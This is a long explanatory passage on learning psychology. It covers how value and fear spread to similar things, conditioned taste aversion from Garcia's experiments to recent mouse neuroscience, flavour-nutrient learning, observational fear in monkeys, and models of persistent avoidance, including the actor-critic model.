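This is almost the same design as the preconditioning experiment, in which rats wouldn't press a lever for the first cue. The two results may be compatible, because people need only a mild preference to choose between two pictures, whereas the rats had to work for a cue that brought nothing else. The human result shows that value can spread backwards along a remembered link, but not that the first picture became a secondary reinforcer.

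Language provides many more links of this type. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* describes research on responses that spread between stimuli related only by convention, such as a word and the thing it names. Most participants in this research have been people.

### From one cat to all animals

Value can also spread through concepts. Suppose a child with no opinion of animals has a delightful afternoon with a cat, an experience worth 1. Her estimates for cats and for animals both start at 0. She moves her estimate for cats 40% of the way towards 1, and her estimate for animals 40% of the way towards her new estimate for cats. Cats are now worth 0.40 to her and animals 0.16. A puppy she has never met starts at 0.16 instead of 0, because value has spread from cats to animals in general, and from there to the puppy.

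Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues found in 2012 that fear can also spread across a category. They showed people many pictures of animals and tools, and gave shocks with pictures from only one of the two categories. People came to expect a shock when they saw a picture from that category of an animal or tool they hadn't been shown before.

Categories can also mislead. A lion is a cat, but a child who likes cats should not value a lion on the path ahead at 0.40. She has to predict what this lion will do, which depends on whether there is a fence. She would also count the same pleasant afternoon three times if she judged her next meeting with the cat by adding up her values for that cat, for cats and for animals.

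Rigoli suggests that abstract values might form in a similar way. His example is a person who, through social approval, has learned to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and being submissive to their parents. The person's brain might infer that all three serve a single, more general end, "respecting tradition". The person would then pursue that end in new situations. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative and untested.

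Several abstract ends would fit the same examples. The person might equally infer "pleasing my parents" or "fitting in with my neighbours", and these would lead to different behaviour after a move to another country. Adults also tell children to respect tradition, so a test would have to separate what people infer from what they are told. A researcher could reward several concrete acts that share an unstated principle, then see whether people will give something up to follow that principle in a new case.

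### The doubts about Little Albert

John Watson and Rosalie Rayner's 1920 study is the most famous account of a fear spreading to similar things, but also one of the weakest. It describes a baby, "Albert B.", who at about nine months showed no fear of a white rat, a rabbit or a dog. When he was 11 months old, Watson and Rayner struck a steel bar behind him as he touched the rat. After seven pairings of rat and noise, Albert cried and crawled away when he saw the rat without the noise. Five days later he also cried at a rabbit and a fur coat, reacted less strongly to a dog and cotton wool, and played happily with wooden blocks.

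Watson and Rayner tested only one child and judged his reactions by eye. With no comparison baby, they couldn't tell whether Albert had learned to fear furry things or whether a series of frightening noises had made him wary of anything that moved. The blocks don't settle this, because they were familiar and stayed still. The researchers later struck the bar while showing him the rabbit and the dog, so his later reactions to those animals can't count as generalisation. He also calmed down when he sucked his thumb, so they repeatedly took it out of his mouth to get a reaction.

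Ben Harris showed in 1979 that textbooks had made the story neater by adding objects that Albert never saw and a cure that never took place. Historians have since proposed two babies as the real Albert, one of whom was seriously ill. In 2021 Russell Powell and Rodney Schmaltz re-examined Watson's film and concluded that the conditioning had largely failed. Evidence that fear spreads to similar things therefore has to come from later experiments.

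### Wide gradients in anxious people

Shmuel Lissek and colleagues ran one of the most influential of these studies in 2010, with 19 patients with panic disorder and 19 healthy people. Participants saw rings of different sizes. The ring at one end of the range sometimes came with a shock, and the ring at the other end never did. The researchers measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden noise, because fear makes this reflex stronger. In healthy people, the fear spread only to the ring closest in size to the dangerous one, but in patients it spread to rings up to three steps away.

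In 2022 Samuel Cooper and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found wider fear generalisation in people with anxiety-related disorders than in comparison groups. The panic result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but the pooled findings don't show whether wide generalisation causes anxiety or results from it. *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* (Kaczkurkin and Lissek, 2013) reports wide generalisation among people who tend to overestimate threats, and suggests that any link with obsessive-compulsive symptoms may be specific to that tendency.

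A general learning deficit doesn't seem to explain why value spreads too far, at least in other primates. In *Individual differences in behavioral and cardiovascular reactivity to emotive stimuli*, seven animals, about a quarter of those tested, never learned to respond differently to a danger signal and a safety signal. All seven could tell the same two signals apart when the outcome was a reward.

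These studies use startled blinks to measure how widely fear spreads, but they don't measure whether people give anything up because of it. In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018) penalized avoidance. People saw flower-like shapes, some of which were likely to bring a painful shock unless they pressed an escape button. Every five presses added one shock at the end of the block. Some of the shapes were harmless but resembled a dangerous one so closely that people could tell them apart only 75% of the time. Twenty-six people did this in a brain scanner, and 482 did an online version in which they lost money instead of receiving shocks.

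The people in the scanner escaped from the harmless lookalikes on 22% of trials, about as often as expected if they were only mistaking them for the harmful shapes. Norbury and colleagues therefore compared models of how people learned over the whole task. The best model included these mistakes, but it also let value spread between shapes that people could tell apart, and it separately set how far harm and safety each spread.

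| Group | Width of spread from harm | Width of spread from safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Online | 0.70 | 0.06 |

A bad outcome changed how people valued similar shapes much more than a harmless one did. In the online group, spread from harm was slightly wider in people with more anxious personalities and narrower in apathetic people, but had no clear relation to total scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The researchers didn't measure online participants' eyesight or screen conditions, so some of this group's apparently wide generalisation could be difficulty seeing the shapes.

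### When is wide generalisation a mistake?

Spreading fear to a harmless thing is sometimes the best policy. If p is the probability of harm, H is how bad the harm would be and C is the cost of avoiding it, then avoidance is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

In Norbury's task, pressing to escape carried a penalty equal to a fifth of a shock. Suppose someone thinks a shape has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous shapes always bring a shock. Doing nothing brings 0.25 shocks on average, so pressing is better, even though the shape is probably safe. If dangerous shapes brought a shock only 60% of the time, doing nothing would bring 0.15 shocks on average, and it would be better not to press.

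When a missed threat would do more harm than needless avoidance, an agent can reasonably avoid something it knows is probably harmless, but that doesn't justify overestimating the danger. After the task, the online participants rated their expectation of a loss from the harmless lookalikes at 63 out of 100 on average. Those shapes had never led to a loss, so the rating was too high, whether the cause was wide generalisation or poor eyesight. The scanner group's average of 30 is much easier to defend.

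Avoidance that starts out sensible can also become a mistake as the person has to give up more for it. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives the example of someone who has a car accident at a junction and later avoids all driving, not just that junction. Avoiding the junction adds a few minutes to a journey, but giving up driving might mean losing a job, and most of the journeys the person gives up would have been safe.

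Experience corrects some of these mistakes more easily than others. A child who expects too much of a bakery will go in, find no sweets and lower her estimate. But someone who presses the escape button whenever a harmless shape appears never learns that nothing would have happened without it, and a driver who stays at home has the same problem.

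## How do foods become liked or disliked through their later effects?

Suppose a child eats prawns for the first time at lunch and vomits at teatime. Months later, the smell of prawns still makes her feel sick. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. Most conditioning takes several pairings of two events that occur within seconds of each other, but here one meal was enough, even though the sickness came hours later.

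Temporal-difference learning handles this case badly. In the juice example, eligibility traces shrank by a factor of 0.72 per step. If each step lasts a second, less than a hundred-millionth of the prawns' trace remains after a minute. Slower fading doesn't solve the problem. A trace that lost only 0.005% per second would still be at about half strength after four hours, but everything the child did after lunch would have a larger trace than the prawns, so its learned value would fall more than theirs.

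### Sweet water and radiation

John Garcia found the effect by accident in the early 1950s, while studying radiation at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. His rats avoided the plastic water bottles in the radiation chambers but drank normally from glass bottles. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. To test this, he, Donald Kimeldorf and Robert Koelling (1955) let rats drink a sweet saccharin solution during exposure to gamma radiation. *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (American Scientist, 2015) recounts that these rats later drank much less saccharin than rats that had not had saccharin paired with radiation. The aversion lasted more than a month after a single exposure.

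Because the rats drank while the radiation was on, the experiment couldn't show how long a delay between the two would still produce an aversion. In 1966 Garcia, Koelling and Frank Ervin gave rats saccharin, then waited before injecting apomorphine, a drug that makes rats ill. The rats still acquired an aversion when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink, though longer delays made the aversion weaker. Lin, Arthurs and Reilly (2016), in *Conditioned taste aversions*, cite later animal experiments that found strong aversions with delays of one to six hours, and one that found an aversion after 24 hours. In questionnaires, people have described aversions to foods they ate up to seven hours before falling ill, but such memories are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

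Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then asked whether rats link illness to tastes in particular. Each time a rat licked a spout, it received saccharin-flavoured water and set off a flashing light and a clicker. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium chloride, and shocked the feet of others. After several sessions, they tested the taste separately from the light and sound.

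| Drink in the test | Rats that had been ill | Rats that had been shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet water, no light or clicks | Avoided it | Drank it |
| Plain water with light and clicks | Drank it | Avoided it |

These results only make sense if some cues are easier to link to some outcomes than to others. The shocked rats didn't avoid the sweet water, so tastes weren't simply easier to notice than lights. Nor was illness simply a worse punishment than shock, because the ill rats didn't avoid the light and clicks. Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, found the same pattern in hungry rats, which linked illness to the flavour of food pellets and shock to their size.

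Several journals rejected the 1966 paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few. In *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski quotes one researcher who called Garcia's findings "no more likely than birdshit in a cuckoo clock".

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, raises a fairer objection, that the famous experiment had no control groups. A shock might make a rat wary of any light or sound for a while, and illness might make it wary of any taste, even if the rat hasn't linked the cue to the punishment. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist, but that the effect of shock was gone within five minutes and the effect of illness within six hours.

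They then designed an experiment in which neither effect could matter. Each rat experienced one cue, either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed once by shock or by lithium, which made it ill. The next day it received the other punishment without the cue, so all these rats had the same history of illness and shock. In the test several days later, the rats almost completely avoided the taste if illness had followed it, and the light if shock had followed it. They showed no sign of learning when shock had followed the taste or illness had followed the light.

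The bias also appears before rats have had much chance to learn it. One-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears are still closed, learned to avoid a taste after illness and a cardboard floor after shock, but not the taste after shock or the floor after illness. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that have used the full crossed design, five of them from his own laboratory. That is few for such a famous result, but the later experiments filled the gaps in the original.

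### What the findings overturned

According to Gradowski, these results contradicted three principles of mid-century learning theory: that a cue must come close in time to the outcome, that the pairing must be repeated, and that any cue can be linked equally well to any outcome. Ivan Pavlov had claimed that an experimenter could turn any natural phenomenon into a signal.

Domjan thinks the loss of the third principle did the most damage. Theorists could treat the long delays as an exception, because nobody has found learning across delays of four to six hours in other situations. They couldn't treat selective association as an exception, because the crossed design reveals a bias in how rats learn about shock as much as in how they learn about illness. Psychologists later made a similar argument about people's fears of snakes.

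Much of the older theory survived. Kwok and Boakes (2015), in *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*, note that taste aversions share most of their properties with other conditioning. Two cues compete for the blame, for instance, and a familiar cue is harder to condition than a new one. The Rescorla–Wagner formula can also accommodate selectivity if the learning rate depends on the combination of cue and outcome:

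ΔV = α(cue, outcome) × (R − ΣV)

For a rat, α would be large when taste is paired with illness and close to 0 when light is paired with illness. This change describes the bias but doesn't explain it, and Kwok and Boakes say no well-specified theory of association has tried to explain it.

### Why the delay can be so long

Rats have learned to avoid a drink because of its temperature even when the illness came later, although the liquid must have reached body temperature soon after they swallowed it. This is the best evidence against an early suggestion that an aftertaste lingers until the sickness starts, so that there is no real delay. The *American Scientist* article suggests a newer version of this idea, in which taste receptors in the gut could bridge part of the delay, but these wouldn't help a rat remember how cold a drink was.

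Memories of tastes might instead fade unusually slowly. In that case, a rat should also be able to link two tastes that are far apart in time. To test this, researchers give a rat one taste and then another. Later, they give it the second taste again and make it ill. If the rat has linked the two tastes, it should then avoid the first as well. Rats have done so only when the tastes were no more than a few seconds apart.

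In 1971 Sam Revusky proposed that a delay weakens learning only because of what happens during it. A rat waiting for a shock sees and hears many other things that it could associate with the shock. Before a rat becomes ill, it usually meets no other new taste, and it has little tendency to associate sights and sounds with illness. Revusky tested this by giving rats saccharin, then either vinegar or water 15 minutes later, and injecting lithium an hour after that to make them ill. The vinegar weakened the aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more.

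The Rescorla–Wagner formula doesn't readily explain how two tastes could compete after a single illness, because cues in it compete only once they already predict something, and on the first pairing neither taste does. Kwok and Boakes suggest that an illness consists of several bouts of nausea, and that each bout is paired separately with the rat's memories of what it ate. Suppose α is 0.4 for each taste, and the full aversion is 1.

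| Aversion to the sweet taste | Sweet taste only | Sweet taste, then sour taste |
|---|---|---|
| After the first bout | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the second bout | 0.64 | 0.48 |

When one taste precedes the nausea, the first bout leaves 0.6 of the nausea unpredicted, so the second bout adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the aversion. When two tastes precede it, each is worth 0.4 after the first bout, so only 0.2 is left unpredicted and the second bout adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the aversion to the sweet taste. In experiments, rats drank sucrose and received lithium, which causes nausea, 65 minutes later. A sour drink in between weakened their aversion to sucrose. It interfered more if it came late in the delay, if the rats drank it in the same place as the sucrose, and if they had never tasted it before.

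Revusky's theory has more trouble explaining why aversions weaken with longer delays, even when the experimenter adds no competing taste. His supporters assume that many weak competitors accumulate, but this is an explanation after the fact unless they can identify the competitors. Kwok and Boakes suggest the rats' ordinary food, which is usually available during the delay, and sights or smells that remind the rats of food. Their evidence on reminders is mixed. An almond flavour interfered with learning about sucrose after two pairings with the sour taste, but had the opposite effect after six.

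If Revusky is right, animals should also be able to learn about ordinary rewards over long delays, provided nothing relevant happens in the meantime. In an experiment published in 1973, rats chose an arm of a maze, went back to their home cages, and got food the next day only if they had chosen correctly. They seemed to learn which arm to choose, but other researchers have long questioned whether the data are reliable.

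Another theory is that the rat spends the delay learning that the taste is safe. In support of this, rats that drank a solution twice before a single poisoning learned less aversion than rats that drank it only the second time. The theory's proponents also found that one harmless drink protected a flavour against later aversion for at least three weeks. Kwok and Boakes found a much shorter effect when they measured how strongly a familiar sour taste interfered with learning about sucrose. Rats that had last had the sour taste ten days earlier responded as if it were new.

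Garcia came to think that animals have a special system for defending the gut. Similarly, Rozin and James Kalat (1971) argued that animals have different learning mechanisms for different kinds of problem. But Domjan's results with one-day-old rats are hard for both Garcia and Revusky to explain. The newborns already linked taste with illness selectively, but only if the illness came immediately, not after 30 or 90 minutes. The ability to learn despite a delay developed later, at about the same age as other forms of working memory. The newborns' bias seems to be innate, but learning despite a delay apparently depends on memory abilities that rats also use for other purposes.

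### How sickness reactivates the memory of a flavour

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brains of mice link a flavour to illness that comes later. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid and an hour later received lithium chloride, which made them ill. If the flavour was new to them, they strongly avoided it when offered it again two days later. If it was familiar, they did not learn to link it with the illness.

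The researchers first used a protein that marks recently active neurons to map activity throughout the brain. The central amygdala, part of a region important for emotional learning, was active when the mice first drank the new flavour, when they became ill, and when they tasted it again. The researchers then recorded from hundreds of individual neurons there. The new flavour activated about a third of them, compared with about 17% for a familiar flavour and 10% for water.

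The response to the new flavour faded soon after the mice stopped drinking. When the lithium took effect, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again, while those for water and familiar flavours did not. Hindbrain neurons that respond to malaise seem to cause this reactivation. Stimulating them had the same effect as lithium, and destroying them reduced the reactivation.

The sickness sets off the flavour's neurons again, so the mouse evidently doesn't need to keep them firing for an hour. Zimmerman's team think the new flavour leaves these neurons unusually easy to excite, and they found that an enzyme involved in this, protein kinase A, became more active after new flavours but not after familiar ones. A new flavour's distinctive pattern of activity broke down rapidly if no malaise signal reactivated it, which fits the idea that mice learn when a food is safe.

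Kwok and Boakes had proposed a similar idea ten years earlier, that nausea activates memories of recent food more strongly than other memories. However, some of the evidence linking reactivation to learning is correlational. The neurons that the malaise signal reactivated most were the ones most active when the mouse later tasted the drink. Researchers have yet to test whether blocking the enzyme would prevent the reactivation, or how long the neurons stay excitable. The results also don't explain why the memory of a light that flashed during the meal isn't reactivated in the same way.

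In the preprint *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose another part of the mechanism. They found that neurons in the same part of the hindbrain release the chemical acetylcholine into the central amygdala when a mouse drinks something new and again when it later feels ill. In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to help bridge the delay between the drink and the illness.

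### Does the taste itself become unpleasant?

A rat that refuses a drink may dislike the taste, or may only expect it to cause illness. Researchers can tell these apart by watching how the rat responds to the taste. Rats lick in longer runs when a drink tastes good, and they gape, a movement similar to retching, when a taste is very unpleasant. Lin and colleagues report that rats lick in shorter runs when a drink has a flavour they associate with illness, and that strong aversions also cause gaping. So the prawns in the opening example probably taste worse to the child than they did at lunch.

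Shock has a different effect. In 1977 Linda Brett gave rats a flavoured drink for 60 seconds at a time and shocked them halfway through. The rats learned to hold back until the shock was over, then drank eagerly. They had evidently learned to treat the taste as a danger signal without coming to dislike it.

An addictive drug can raise or lower a cue's value, depending on whether the cue is a place or a taste. Mice are attracted to a compartment where they have received cocaine, but rats drink less of a flavour that comes before an injection of cocaine, morphine or amphetamine, even at doses they otherwise find rewarding. Linda Parker and colleagues tested many such drugs and saw no significant gaping, so they concluded that the rats were avoiding the flavour without disliking it. Lin and colleagues disagree, because gaping indicates only strong disgust, so rats could mildly dislike a flavour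 without gaping. In their experiments, morphine and amphetamine made rats like the flavour less, judging by how they licked. Others have suggested that rats drink less because the flavour compares badly with the drug that follows.

### Blaming the wrong food

Chemotherapy often causes severe nausea, and many patients come to dislike foods they ate around the time of treatment, even though they know the drugs made them sick. Ilene Bernstein reported an experiment on this in children with cancer in 1978. She gave some children an ice cream with an unusual flavour shortly before chemotherapy. When she later offered it again, they ate less of it than children who had eaten it without having chemotherapy, or who had received chemotherapy without the ice cream. These comparisons make it unlikely that the illness had reduced the children's appetites or that they disliked the ice cream from the start.

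Bernstein and her colleagues then used this effect to protect the children's ordinary diets. If a child ate something new before treatment, the child tended to develop an aversion to the new flavour, and ordinary foods were affected less. In a later version, Bernstein and Daniel Broberg gave children strongly flavoured sweets between a meal and chemotherapy. A scapegoat flavour works much as Revusky's vinegar did. Because it is new and distinctive, it competes well with familiar food for association with the illness, and the child can avoid it afterwards without missing important nutrients.

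Lin and colleagues argue that the learning process doesn't depend on what caused the illness. It links a recent taste to whatever bodily disturbance follows, even when the patient knows the real cause. Motion sickness can also produce taste aversions, as can running or swimming in rats. Rats acquire aversions even if they are anaesthetised from just after they drink until the illness has passed, so they don't need to be awake for the illness.

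In the wild, blaming a harmless food for nausea probably does little harm. Most poisons enter an animal's body in its food, and a rat that wrongly gives up one harmless plant can usually eat another. Lin and colleagues consider false alarms essential, since missing a single poison may be fatal. These mistakes matter more during chemotherapy, because the nausea is far stronger than in most animal experiments and the patient badly needs to eat. Food aversions can contribute to malnutrition, and in the most extreme cases patients postpone or abandon treatment. A patient who stops eating a food also loses the chance to find out that it is harmless.

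### Foods that become attractive

Delayed effects can also make a flavour more attractive. In the 1960s Garcia's group fed rats a diet lacking thiamine (vitamin B1), gave them a flavoured solution to drink, and injected them with the vitamin some time later. The rats came to drink more of the solution.

Anthony Sclafani and colleagues in Brooklyn built an apparatus called the "electronic esophagus". When a rat drank a flavoured liquid containing no nutrients, a pump put a solution of carbohydrate or fat directly into its stomach. On other occasions, the rat drank a different flavour and the pump delivered only water. The rats developed a strong preference for the flavour that came with nutrients, although they never tasted the nutrients. Bypassing the mouth matters because the taste of sugar or fat might itself produce the preference. That taste would also come closer in time to the nutrient's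 effects than the earlier flavour does, so it could weaken learning about the flavour, as vinegar does when the later effect is illness.

Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) separated taste from energy by using mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. At first, these mice did not prefer sugar water to plain water. After several sessions with both, they came to prefer the spout that had supplied sugar, but they developed no such preference for a spout that had supplied sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Sugar also raised dopamine in their nucleus accumbens, while sucralose did not.

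These mice could not have learned to value the spout from its sweetness. The body's response to energy after a meal therefore seems to be a primary reward, separate from the sweetness that newborn babies enjoy. This would allow animals to learn that a food is nourishing even if it doesn't taste sweet. More recent experiments in mice suggest that dopamine released in another part of the amygdala, the basolateral amygdala, drives this learning. Stimulating dopamine fibres there strengthened the learning without affecting other feeding behaviour, and silencing neurons in the area prevented it.

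The same flavour can be paired with both a nutrient and illness. Andrea Tracy gave rats two flavours, one with an infusion of fat into the gut and the other with an infusion of carbohydrate, then followed one of the combinations with lithium, which made them ill. The rats later drank less of the flavour that had come before the illness. They also drank less of the nutrient paired with that flavour when they first tasted it by mouth, although it had gone only into their gut during training.

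The evidence in people is less consistent. In 1990 Leann Birch and colleagues found that young children came to prefer a flavour paired with a high-calorie drink over one paired with a low-calorie drink. Experiments with adults have often found little or no change in preference, and in 2012 Martin Yeomans asked in the title of a review whether flavour–nutrient learning in humans was "an elusive phenomenon".

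This learning is hard to study in people, partly for practical reasons. If researchers add sugar to one of two drinks, they change its taste as well as its energy, and people may come to like the flavour because it accompanied sweetness. Even if researchers add a nearly tasteless carbohydrate instead, participants have decades of experience with similar flavours and eat other meals between sessions, whereas a laboratory rat has eaten little besides pellets. People may learn about nutrients in the same way as rats but do most of this learning in childhood, in which case short experiments on adults with familiar flavours would probably miss it.

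The effects of artificial sweeteners are also uncertain. In experiments described in American Scientist, rats that consumed calorie-free sweeteners gained more weight and were worse at limiting their sugar intake. The proposed explanation is that sweetness without calories weakens the learned link between the taste and the energy that normally follows. Similar associations between sweeteners and weight gain in people are harder to interpret, because people who are already gaining weight may be more likely to choose diet drinks.

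## Where do fears and avoidance come from, and why do they last?

The child who was sick after eating prawns learned to dislike them from her own nausea, but many fears don't come from direct experience like this. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues note in *Avoidance learning* (2015) that patients who avoid harmless things don't always report a traumatic event that started the avoidance. Some dislikes are inborn, and people and animals can also learn a fear by watching others who are afraid.

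### Inborn dislikes and direct harm

Pain and nausea are primary punishments, but some animals also have an inborn dislike of things that only signal danger. Mice and deer avoid areas that smell of the active chemicals in a predator's urine, even if they have never met that predator. Krypotos and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown a similar effect in people.

Evolution can only build in a dislike of dangers that lasted for many generations, so animals have to learn about the rest. The simplest way to learn that something is dangerous is to experience it together with harm, as when a rat freezes in the box where it got a shock the day before. In people, such pairings also produce an urge to keep away. Krypotos and colleagues showed people two geometric shapes and gave them shocks after only one. They then took off the electrodes and had people move towards or away from the shapes in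 a computer task. People were faster at avoiding the shock shape and approaching the safe one than at doing the reverse, even though they could no longer get a shock.

### Monkeys that learned fear from a film

Learning to fear snakes through direct experience is risky, because the first bite may be fatal. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys could learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, and whether they would learn to fear flowers as easily.

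They filmed two monkeys that were terrified of snakes, then edited the footage so that the same terrified behaviour seemed to be a reaction to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions, which added up to 144 one-minute scenes of fear. Both versions also showed the filmed monkeys calmly reaching over wooden blocks for food.

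The observers were tested before and after the films by having to reach over toy snakes or flowers to get a treat. Before the films, both groups reached quickly. After them, the monkeys that had watched the snake film took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and showed more signs of fear, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. The monkeys that had watched the flower film showed no significant fear of flowers.

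The filmed fear was identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the objects. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned at similar rates whether snakes or flowers on film signalled a reward, so the flowers weren't simply hard to learn about. Cook and Mineka then repeated the test with 20 monkeys, using a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and the observers learned to fear only the crocodile.

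The groups were small, so the results don't prove that a monkey can't learn to fear a flower. In the snake and flower experiment, some results from a second test apparatus also fell just short of statistical significance.

### Are some fears easier to learn?

The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that evolution prepared people to learn certain fears quickly. This would explain why phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are common while phobias of electrical sockets are rare, even though sockets are at least as likely to hurt someone today.

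Arne Öhman and colleagues tested this "preparedness" by giving people shocks while showing them pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms. They measured sweating through changes in the skin's electrical conductance. Once the shocks stopped, the response to snakes and spiders usually took longer to fade than the response to flowers and mushrooms. But Cook and Mineka cite a 1987 review of failures to replicate this, and doubt that the skin response measures fear, since it may only show that a picture has caught someone's attention. Adults have also already heard bad things about snakes, so the difference may come from earlier learning.

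The monkeys are better evidence, because they had no earlier experience of snakes or flowers. Ohman and Mineka (2001) proposed in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that the brain has an evolved "fear module" centred on the amygdala. They argued that ancient threats activate it automatically and that conscious reasoning has little control over it.

A later test with young children fits the idea less well. In 2008 Kathrin Dubi and colleagues had mothers react with fear or disgust to rubber snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms while their toddlers watched. The toddlers' wariness of the flowers and mushrooms then increased about as much as their wariness of the snakes and spiders. A mother's warning may be convincing enough to hide a small bias toward learning to fear snakes and spiders, or toddlers may trust their mothers about anything new.

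The evidence for preparedness is therefore good in monkeys, which learn some fears more easily than others, and weaker in people. Even the monkey experiments don't show that these fears are easier to learn because they involve things that were dangerous to the monkeys' ancestors. A toy snake differs from a flower in many ways, and two pairs of toys are too few to tell which difference matters.

### Fear as a motive

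A learned fear can make an animal freeze, but it can also motivate the animal to learn new behavior. In 1948 Neal Miller put rats in a white compartment with an electrified floor, and they learned to escape through an open door into a black one. He then stopped the shocks and closed the door. A rat could now open it only by turning a small wheel, which none of them had needed to do before. About half the rats learned to turn the wheel, and they got faster with practice. When Miller disconnected the wheel and made a bar open the door instead, these rats stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar.

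The rats felt no shocks while learning either action, so relief from pain can't have taught them. Miller concluded that the white compartment had become frightening, that fear drove the rats to try things, and that a drop in fear rewarded whatever let them escape. These results parallel the new-action tests for secondary reinforcers, since a rat will learn a new action to escape a place it has learned to fear, much as it will to produce a tone that once came with food.

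The black compartment might also have become attractive in its own right, because the pain used to stop there. Miller's experiment can't distinguish between running away from one compartment and running towards the other.

### What rewards successful avoidance?

When a rat escapes from a shock, the pain stops, which rewards the escape. But if the rat leaves as soon as it hears a warning tone, it isn't shocked, so there is no pain to stop. The rat spends most of its life without being shocked, so why would another moment without a shock strengthen the habit of leaving?

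Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, published in 1947, was the most influential answer:

1. The animal learns by classical conditioning to fear the warning signal.
2. It then learns by instrumental conditioning to do whatever gets it away from the signal, because its fear drops when it does.

In this theory, the animal acts to escape the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product. If so, avoidance should eventually stop after the experimenter switches off the shocks, because the signal would keep appearing without a shock, the fear would fade, and the animal would have no reason to act.

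In a 1953 study, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a severe shock, then turned the shock off. The dogs kept jumping, some for hundreds of trials. Many continued even when the experimenters began to shock them for jumping.

The dogs didn't look afraid, which makes it harder to defend Mowrer's theory by saying they still were. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* recounts Solomon's remark that such animals "learn to relax" when the signal comes on. Kamin and colleagues later checked this by playing a warning signal to rats working for food. The signal interrupted the work less in rats that had practised avoiding shock 27 times than in rats with less practice, so well-practised avoidance evidently needs little visible fear.

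Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that come at regular intervals without any warning. This is a smaller problem for the theory, because the passage of time can act as a signal. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, adds that theorists came to define fear as an internal state or expectation rather than as visible distress. That definition lets the theory account for the relaxed dogs, but makes the theory harder to test.

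Some avoidance may need no reward at all. Robert Bolles argued around 1970 that a frightened animal has a few inborn defences, such as fleeing and freezing, and only needs to learn when to use them. Rats learn much faster to avoid shock by running on a wheel than by rearing up on it. But they also learn bar pressing more quickly if it gives them access to a safe place than if it only cancels the shock, so the action's consequences must matter too.

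### Why a calm dog keeps jumping

In 2010 Tiago Maia showed that the actor–critic model, a standard method from reinforcement learning, could explain the dogs' behavior. Lloyd and Dayan (2016) describe the model's two parts in *Safety out of control*. The critic learns the value of each state, and the actor stores how strongly the agent tends to choose each action. The same prediction error trains both.

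Suppose a dog has learned that a buzzer means shock, so the buzzer has a value of −1. The far side of the barrier has a value of 0. The experimenter then switches off the shock, and the dog happens to jump. The dog has gone from −1 to 0, which is an error of +1. With a learning rate of 0.5 for both parts, and ignoring discounting, the jumps go like this:

| Jump | Prediction error | Value of the buzzer afterwards | Tendency to jump afterwards |
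|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

This account explains well what rewards avoidance. The buzzer leads the dog to expect a shock, so when no shock comes, the outcome is better than expected, and this positive error strengthens the jump. Mowrer's relief plays a similar role. The two accounts differ later, when the buzzer's value has returned almost to 0. By then the errors are also close to 0, but an error of 0 doesn't weaken a habit. The habit would weaken only if jumping led to an outcome worse than expected, which never happens.

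The model doesn't imply that avoidance lasts forever. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a similar model in which each jump carries a small penalty. If the penalty is 0.05, the buzzer's value settles at −0.05. If the dog is then too slow to jump once and gets no shock, the outcome is slightly better than expected, which strengthens waiting. In the rodent data reported there, avoidance lasted for many shock-free trials but had weakened after 270.

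Solomon also found that the fear came back when the dogs couldn't jump, which is harder to explain. In the table, the buzzer is almost harmless by the tenth jump, so a dog behind a blocked barrier should stay calm. A more detailed model can account for the returning fear by giving each moment of the wait its own value. A dog that always jumps after two seconds never finds out that the ninth second is now safe, so that moment remains frightening.

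Peter Lovibond's expectancy theory explains the same finding through belief. The dog expects a shock if it doesn't jump, so it is calm only as long as it can jump. People seem to hold such beliefs too. In an experiment by Jan De Houwer and colleagues, which Krypotos and colleagues describe, people rated a shock as more likely when they couldn't use the button that had previously cancelled it. A person could have both a habit and a belief, so the two explanations are compatible. But only the belief can change as soon as the person hears that the shocks have stopped.

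### Safety signals

A safety signal is a cue that predicts the absence of a punishment that would otherwise be likely. The Rescorla–Wagner formula shows how it could gain positive value. If an experimental box has a value of −0.5 because shocks often come there, and no shock comes when a light is on, the prediction error is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the light gains 0.15. The light would gain nothing in a box where shocks never came.

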